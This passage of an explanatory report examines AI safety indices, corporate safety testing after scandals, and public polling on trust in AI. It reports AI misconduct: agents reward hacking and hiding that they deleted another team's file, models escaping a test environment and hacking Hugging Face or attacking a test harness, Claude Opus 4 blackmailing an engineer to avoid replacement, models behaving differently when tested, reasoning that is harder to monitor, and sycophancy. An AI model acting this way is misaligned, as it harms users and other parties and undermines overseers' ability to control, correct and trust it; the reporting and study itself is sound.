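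Comparing only the six companies that appear in all three editions removes one of these problems. Their average score was about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so some of the gain seems to have lasted. But nearly all of the remaining gain came from one small company, AI21 Labs, whose score rose from 25 to 66. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 38, then 50, then 38 again. Among them, Amazon rose from 12 to 39 between 2023 and 2025, while Meta fell from first place in the group to last.

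The harder questions in 2025 may explain part of that fall, but not all of it. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped answering questions they used to answer. Even AI21 Labs, which published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, did not publish them for its 2025 model.

The scores also offer some evidence about motives. Five of the largest developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suppose that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. In interviews, practitioners likewise described fear of bad press as a much stronger motive than hope of good press. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can insist on answers. A company facing copyright lawsuits, however, has a good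 reason to say nothing about its training data, regardless of public opinion.

### More disclosure without more testing

A higher score on such an index means that a company has disclosed more, but not necessarily that it has tested more or that its models are safer.

Suppose a developer runs 30 safety tests on each model and publishes none of them. After a poor ranking embarrasses the developer, it publishes all 30 the next year. Its score goes up, but it has done no new testing and its model behaves as before. If it then adds ten tests because outsiders point out what is missing, the model becomes safer only if the developer also fixes the problems the tests reveal.

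The 2025 index gives a company a point for evaluating its model's risks before release and publishing the results, whether the model helps with 1% of dangerous requests or 40%. Only ten of the 100 indicators cover the model's risks and the measures against them, while others cover matters such as water use and the company's organisation chart. A company could therefore score 90 without publishing a single safety test of its model. IBM scored a record 95, which makes it the most open of the 13 companies about how it builds and sells its models, but the score is weak evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

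Disclosure can still improve safety indirectly. A customer who reads a bad result can switch to another company, and a researcher who can repeat a test may find a mistake in it. But this requires detail that companies mostly leave out. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, information that would show whether a model had in effect seen the answers. None published enough detail for an outsider to repeat its safeguard tests.

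Companies can also raise their scores by putting effort into the scoring process. After the researchers sent out provisional scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to their answers, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Many of these changes presumably made the scores more accurate, since the researchers had missed things. But a company with staff to spare for emails and meetings will rank above an equally open company without them.

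Companies have more control over audits they commission themselves. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes how HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired an outside firm to audit it. Critics said HireVue misrepresented the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### Grading promises and whole companies

The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalties, so publicity was one of the few ways to enforce them. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by 2024 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

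These scores are based on what the companies had made public. A zero for security means that a company published no adequate evidence of its precautions, and it may have had good reason to withhold details that could help thieves. It is also unclear from the scores whether the commitments changed what companies did, because there are no comparable scores from before July 2023 or for companies that never signed. A company that already tested its models with outside experts would get full credit for continuing to do so.

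The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies from A to F, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

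An overall grade of this kind combines all three outcomes. Benchmark results count towards the grade for current harms, testing practices towards risk assessment, and openness towards information sharing. A company that moves from C to C+ may have built a safer model or published a policy it already followed, and readers have to check the separate grades to find out which. The grade also depends more on expert judgment than a count of disclosures does, so it is harder to raise with paperwork, but two panels could reasonably disagree about it.

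### Testing the models themselves

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models based on Gray Swan's own tests. Most public safety data still come from the developers themselves. The tracker covers 78 models and has 17 benchmarks, which measure how people could misuse a model, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it behaves when it acts as an agent for a user. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the tracker should help developers agree on common safety standards and help businesses judge the risks of a particular model.

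*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good score instead of doing it properly. The benchmark puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences that large are informative to a buyer, but the 0.3-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, is too small to matter.

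Two other benchmarks measure how often a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Someone who wants such help will try more than once. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 51% (1 − 0.986^50) for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking correctly shows which model resists better, but a reader could easily take first place to mean that the model is safe.

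A developer cannot raise these scores by publishing more, because Gray Swan runs the tests. It also keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. Developers can still train on similar questions, and a model might then learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. Scores can also mislead if a model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells protection for AI systems.

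The tracker is too new to have changed anything, but its first results could serve as the baseline that Raji and Buolamwini lacked for Amazon and Kairos. Finding companies it doesn't name for comparison will be difficult, because it names nearly every important developer. Researchers could instead compare behaviours, as the 2019 audit did with gender and age. They would need to measure the kinds of cheating the tracker covers, along with other misconduct that no public ranking covers, now and again in a year. If only the cheating covered by the tracker became rarer, developers would probably have been working on their scores.

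## Cases in which scandal or criticism led to new tests, or did not

Raji and Buolamwini could estimate the effect of a public audit because they had results from the same test before and after it. Such results are rarely available for a scandal. To credit a scandal with a new safety test, an investigator has to establish that the company did not run the test before, that it introduced the test soon afterwards, and that nothing else happening at the time explains the change. A lawsuit, a new law or a project already under way can lead to a test that looks like a response to public criticism. The company's stated reason is useful evidence, but a company in trouble has a strong incentive to say it has learned from its critics. The company may also drop the test once public attention fades, so the investigator has to check later releases too.

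Famous cases cannot show how often criticism works, but they do reveal what particular companies did under pressure, and sometimes which pressure it was.

### The test that OpenAI did not have

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

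OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed the company's checks. Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had its own experts talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. No release test measured sycophancy, even though researchers at the company were already studying related problems. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated results were good and the trial users liked it.

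Those users' approval was misleading evidence, because training the model on user approval had helped to cause the fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. A company that tries to win trust by maximising approval can therefore make its product less trustworthy.

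Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that GPT‑4o's sycophancy clearly contradicted the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training techniques and more guardrails. The software developer Simon Willison criticised this explanation as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the fuller account that followed a few days later (Willison, 2025). In that account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when other metrics looked good.

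This is a strong case of a scandal leading to a test. OpenAI had no such release test before, promised one four days after it began the rollback, and explicitly connected the test to the episode. No law required the test, and the company was not responding to a lawsuit over the update. It is less clear that OpenAI acted to regain trust, since a company would also withdraw an update that made its product crash and then test for crashes. Public criticism better explains why OpenAI published a second, much longer account.

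OpenAI still reported sycophancy scores for its next major model, in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. But its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May of this year, has no sycophancy score in its chapters on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and bias. OpenAI may still run the promised test internally, but customers can't tell from those chapters.

### Mental health tests after a lawsuit

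On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. The same day, the company published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not mention the lawsuit. OpenAI said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to write more on the subject. It conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

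Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced two additions to the baseline safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The first was emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships or wellbeing. The second was mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

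The first results suggest that the tests were overdue. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI intended only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. In tests of emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%.

OpenAI had deliberately chosen conversations in which a model was likely to fail, so the low scores do not describe ordinary use. The improvement is smaller by other measures. On the mental health test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%, but OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable answers. These comparisons use different cases, and the clinicians' comparison uses a different baseline. Still, a developer that trains a model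 on its own definition of a good answer should expect the largest gain on a test that uses the same definition. Clinicians agreed about whether an answer was good only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining errors are a matter of opinion.

OpenAI had started this work before the lawsuit, although the timing would fit a response to it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company was already working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. In its account of the sycophancy episode in May, the company had also mentioned research on emotional reliance that was not yet part of the release process.

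Besides the lawsuit, OpenAI faced pressure from regulators and legislators. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. In October California passed a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The lawsuit also gave OpenAI a legal reason to improve its tests. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, the legal filings cite GPT-5's system card as evidence that OpenAI's testing for such behaviour was badly inadequate. A company accused of this would want better tests to show a jury, regardless of what its customers thought.

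Most likely, the earlier research enabled OpenAI to introduce the tests within two months, and outside pressure led it to make them a standard requirement that autumn. The company's posts don't show how much of that pressure came from lost public trust rather than from courts and regulators.

OpenAI has kept these tests and made them harder. By May 2026 it was using simulated users that adapt to the model's replies, and scoring every reply instead of only the last one. GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI released it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

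### A break-out during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused some of its AI training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

The incident led directly to a new test. The models had been working on some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI selected some of those problems and planted a second piece of text in the system that runs the exercise. A model that fails at its assigned problem can get this second text by attacking that system, which a well-behaved model should not do. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem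 honestly in 1.3% of attempts.

OpenAI states in the system card that it developed this test after the incident, and it probably would not have built this particular one otherwise. The cause of the pause is less certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident and, separately, to early signs that Astra might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards for such a model even inside the company, so OpenAI might have had to slow down even without the incident.

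OpenAI might have acted on the incident even if it had never become public, since engineers who discover that their models attack other companies' computers have good reason to test for it. The case is therefore better evidence that failures lead to tests than that the desire for trust leads to them.

### Google's late report

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was more about publishing tests than running them. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. It had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models, and had made similar promises to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw the release as breaking both commitments.

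PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, compiled a timeline of Google's statements about a new model in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model internally before release, but did not answer questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had been involved. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the model's release, that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April, it added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

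Before Google published its model card, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued that outsiders could not know whether the company had done any safety tests at all. The practical harm of a missing report is that outsiders cannot tell a company that has tested thoroughly from one that has not tested. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the published card "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was inaccurate.

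In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked the company to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable;
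- name the government bodies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that the British institute had tested the model, but it told *Time* that it had given the institute access only after the March release. It also named three private firms as outside testers. Five months of criticism had led Google to name some testers, but had led to no new test or admission of fault.

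Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, and came close to what the lawmakers had asked for. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its published reports, dates the model's card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Google DeepMind also separately published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. When Google announced the model, it named outside testers and said that the British institute had received early access.

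Google would have needed a faster process even if no lawmaker had written to it, because the law had also changed. In July 2025 Google had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to give regulators a safety report on their most powerful models. In September California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model from January 2026. The faster process may not last. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, and five days later Google DeepMind's list of model cards did not include one for it.

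Google's critics could point to a broken promise, but other developers used the flexibility that voluntary promises leave them. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network, X. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions. It promised to publish those instructions, have someone review every change to them, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

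These measures did not prevent a worse scandal less than two months later, when Grok praised Hitler. The next day xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised the omission. A few days later xAI apologised for the posts and blamed old code, which it had removed. It published the Grok 4 card in August, six weeks after the launch, including results for dishonesty and sycophancy. Criticism may have prompted the card, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code three weeks earlier.

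In January 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but Reuters reporters still obtained such images later that month. The change was a restriction on the product, not a new test. The order of events suggests that government action influenced the company more than public disgust did.

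At least one important customer, the US Department of Defense, seemed undeterred. It announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts about Hitler, and during the January scandal its head said that Grok would join its networks. Under the earlier condition for when testing pays, a scandal matters to a company only in proportion to the share of customers who leave, so even a very public failure gives the company little commercial reason to test more if its largest customers stay.

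### Pressure from competitors

Competition can lead companies to test less, because testing delays releases. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said they were given six months, and that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

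Both accounts could be accurate. A program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, a job that would take a team of people weeks, but it cannot replace an expert who spends two months finding a danger that nobody had written a question about. More testing time alone would not have caught the problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released less than two weeks after the newspaper's report. The company had no test for flattery, and it overruled the experts who noticed something odd.

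The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a more visible concession in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk.

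Anthropic kept testing its models, but the change weakened the consequences of a test result. The old policy required the company to stop if there was evidence that a model was too dangerous for the available safeguards. Under the new one, it has to publish its assessment and can then take its competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic must have expected the change to damage its reputation, since few developers had emphasised their willingness to stop so strongly. Evidently it thought falling behind would be worse, whether for its business or for the world.

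The criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and the organisers cite the decision in February. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

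Anthropic had done better than its rivals in both Stanford's survey of published safety results and the Future of Life Institute's index. This did not protect it from criticism, because the signatories object to what the company is building and how fast. More tests would not answer that objection, since a company could test every model thoroughly, publish all the results and still lose the trust of people who think it should not build the next one. Kaplan's argument for continuing is also hard to settle by testing, because it depends on what Anthropic's competitors would do if it stopped.

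### What candour costs

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described an experiment set in a fictional company. The model read emails indicating that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic reported that when the model had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as pleading with the people in charge.

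Claude Opus 4's use of blackmail in a test made headlines around the world in May, and many readers probably learned little else about the model. A month later Anthropic published a similar experiment on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Readers in May had no way to know that other developers' models would do the same, so Anthropic, which had looked for the fault, appeared to be the only developer whose model had it.

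The economic theory of disclosure predicts that buyers will think badly of a company that stays silent, but only if they know it has something to withhold. The other developers had published no comparable result, so nobody held their silence against them. Google's missing model card drew criticism because Google had promised to publish one. Even a voluntary public commitment is useful because it makes silence noticeable.

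When OpenAI introduced its mental health tests in October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it claimed at the time, and news outlets reported that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. The figure measures distress among users, not harm done by the chatbot. Any product with so many users would have a similar figure, but most companies do not publish theirs.

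In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the technology site eWeek headlined "Why OpenAI's New Model Is So Controversial", Gonzales (2026) treated the company's safety disclosures as the most consequential part of the news. That judgment is defensible because reduced ability to monitor a model is a serious problem, but a competitor with the same problem could have avoided such a headline by not testing for it.

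Publishing information about GPT-5's tests added legal risk to OpenAI's bad publicity, because plaintiffs in the lawsuits over ChatGPT quoted the model's system card against the company in their filings. If OpenAI had published nothing about the tests, the plaintiffs might still have obtained its internal records through the court.

The benefits of candour are harder to find in these cases. Willison's change of mind is a clear example, but he is one specialist, and he compared OpenAI's second account to a good engineering report on a system failure, a kind of document most ChatGPT users have never read. OpenAI also publicly corrected Astra's system card within three weeks of publication, expanding the section on the limits of its alignment tests and replacing health scores calculated with a faulty configuration. A careful reader might reasonably trust the remaining figures more after a company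 admits that some were wrong.

People who read system cards matter more to some companies than to others. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a bank choosing a supplier can ask someone to read the system card behind the headline about blackmail. The bank may even prefer a developer that finds and reports such behaviour, because it will depend on that developer to report the next fault. A company that sells mainly to individuals has more customers who will see only the headline.

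## Opinion surveys on testing and on trust in AI

In opinion polls, large majorities say they want companies to test AI systems and publish the results, while only minorities say they trust the systems or the companies that make them. The polls do not show that more testing would increase trust, because they do not compare people who have heard about a test with people who have not.

### Support for testing and disclosure

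Support for testing is high even when the question mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers "to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

Many respondents, however, would not see slower development as a drawback. In the same poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a survey of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A question that mentioned higher prices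 or a delayed medical tool would be a harder test of support.

The University of Maryland (2025) came closer to such a test. It asked about five proposals before Congress for regulating AI domestically. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five.

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18–19 June for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It asked how strongly they supported or opposed a rule that would make developers publish the safety test results of their most advanced models. Of all respondents, 89% supported the requirement and 55% supported it strongly. Independent review before release also had 89% support, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

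The published answers to the disclosure question add up to 100% without a "not sure" category. When Verasight offered "not sure" on other questions, about a third of respondents chose it, so the 89% who expressed support probably include people with no firm opinion. But even if a third of the sample had no opinion and all of them answered "support", 56% would still be genuine supporters.

Polls that offer alternatives also find a preference for mandatory rules. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% chose mandatory testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing and 12% wanted companies to release AI without testing it first. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, reports that voters chose mandatory safety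 and security standards over every alternative offered. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the sample as 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. Advocacy groups can choose questions that suit them, but these results are in line with those of Quinnipiac and Verasight.

### Who should do the testing

More Americans want outsiders to test AI than want developers to do it. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so some who wanted independent experts may have wanted companies to test as well.

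The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked a broader question about who should determine how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the three most popular answers, and AI companies came fourth.

"Independent experts" is an attractive survey answer partly because it doesn't specify anyone. A real tester has funders, a record and perhaps a contract with the developer, any of which could make people doubt it. Agreement also weakens when people are asked who should be in charge. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI.

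Verasight asked about a real dispute between the US government and Anthropic over one model. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Those 56% may still have been familiar with AI testing in general. But because 89% wanted companies to disclose test results, their answers suggest that many people support disclosure without following the cases in which they could use those results.

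### Trust in systems, companies and governments

Polls that ask about "trust in AI" can produce very different numbers, because a person can trust a chatbot's recipes, distrust the company that made it and have no faith in the government to regulate either.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults on 19–23 March and asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Of these, 21% said most or almost all of the time, 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Vigers and Lall report that 31% of Americans trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, and 60% distrusted it. A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG found more trust worldwide, with 46% of over 48,000 people in 47 countries willing to trust AI systems around the end of 2024.

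Low trust figures may not be a problem. Chatbots make mistakes, so someone who trusts their information only some of the time may be trusting it the right amount. To find out, a pollster would have to ask which answers people trust and then check whether those answers are right.

Surveys show no more trust in AI companies than in AI itself. In September, 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little and 45% had none. People may therefore distrust the companies more than the technology. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from surveys in Europe and the United States. In Britain, Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five people are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies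 compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

Trust in government depends on whether the question is about politicians or public authority. In the September survey that Labow describes, 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents to the same survey disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Yet in Verasight's poll, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies over safety, 16% thought the companies should, and 35% were unsure.

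Much of the dissatisfaction is with governments that do too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. People can therefore have a low opinion of politicians and still want a stronger government body to test AI.

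Many people use AI despite their concerns about it, so a company that looked only at its number of users could easily and wrongly conclude that it had won the public's trust. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024, and that nearly a third of employed adults say their job requires it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons use it every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

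### Trends from 2023 to 2026

Gallup has asked Americans several of the same questions every year since 2023, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the latest results:

| Share of American adults who say that | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
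| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Trust in businesses rose for two years and then slipped, but remains higher than in 2023. The decline was steepest among adults under 30, whose trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket, not just the developers that run most of the prominent safety tests.

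Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half through June 2025. In the 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who considered AI systems trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%. Quinnipiac found that trust in AI-generated information hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026, even though the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

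There is no standard yearly count of safety tests to compare with these figures, but testing clearly grew after the White House commitments of July 2023. The British government founded its testing institute that November, OpenAI added sycophancy and mental health tests in 2025, and Gray Swan launched its public tracker in December 2026.

The growth of AI testing has coincided with more trust, less trust or little change, depending on the survey question and the years compared. Trust as measured by Gallup had risen along with testing by 2025, but it fell over the next year as testing continued to grow. Pew's measure worsened in the year when most of the official testing efforts were only beginning, then barely changed.

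### Why the trends cannot settle the question

A testing programme can raise trust among the people who hear about it without visibly changing the national trend. If one American in ten learns of a new programme and trust among them rises by ten percentage points, while everyone else's stays the same, trust in the whole population rises by one point. The September survey of 2,140 people had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so a comparison of two such surveys would have a margin of about 4.1 points and would almost certainly miss the change. For a share near 27%, each survey would need about 15,000 people to bring the comparison's margin down to one point, even with perfect random sampling.

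Other changes reach far more people. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, and scandals such as Grok's sexualised images made headlines around the world. Fear for jobs has grown too. Among Gallup's respondents under 30, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026, while their trust in businesses fell by ten points. Fear of unemployment is at least as plausible a cause of that fall as the contents of system cards, though these figures do not prove that it was the cause.

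Public warnings are another possible cause of the distrust. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of warnings from prominent people about the technology's risks. Some warnings are based on test results, so testing may have contributed to the distrust.

In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between February–March and June–July 2026. Other opinions changed less. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, both within the margin of error. The 1,241 people who answered both times shifted in the same way, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain the rise in opposition. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents of local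 data centres gave electricity costs as a reason. If such people also come to trust AI companies less, safety testing will not address their complaint about electricity costs.

Distrust may also lead to testing, since companies that test because they want to be trusted should test more when trust is low or falling. OpenAI made its mental health tests a standard requirement during a period of lawsuits and bad publicity. Testing and distrust could therefore rise together even if every test reassured the people who heard about it, just as towns with more fires tend to have more firefighters. This would make it harder to tell from national trends whether testing increases trust.

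### How 35 people in Britain understood assurance

Polls record whether people like the idea of testing but rarely what they think it means. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the successor to CDEI, commissioned focus groups to find out. For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy recruited 35 people with a range of backgrounds and attitudes to technology. Each joined two 90-minute online discussions, a week apart.

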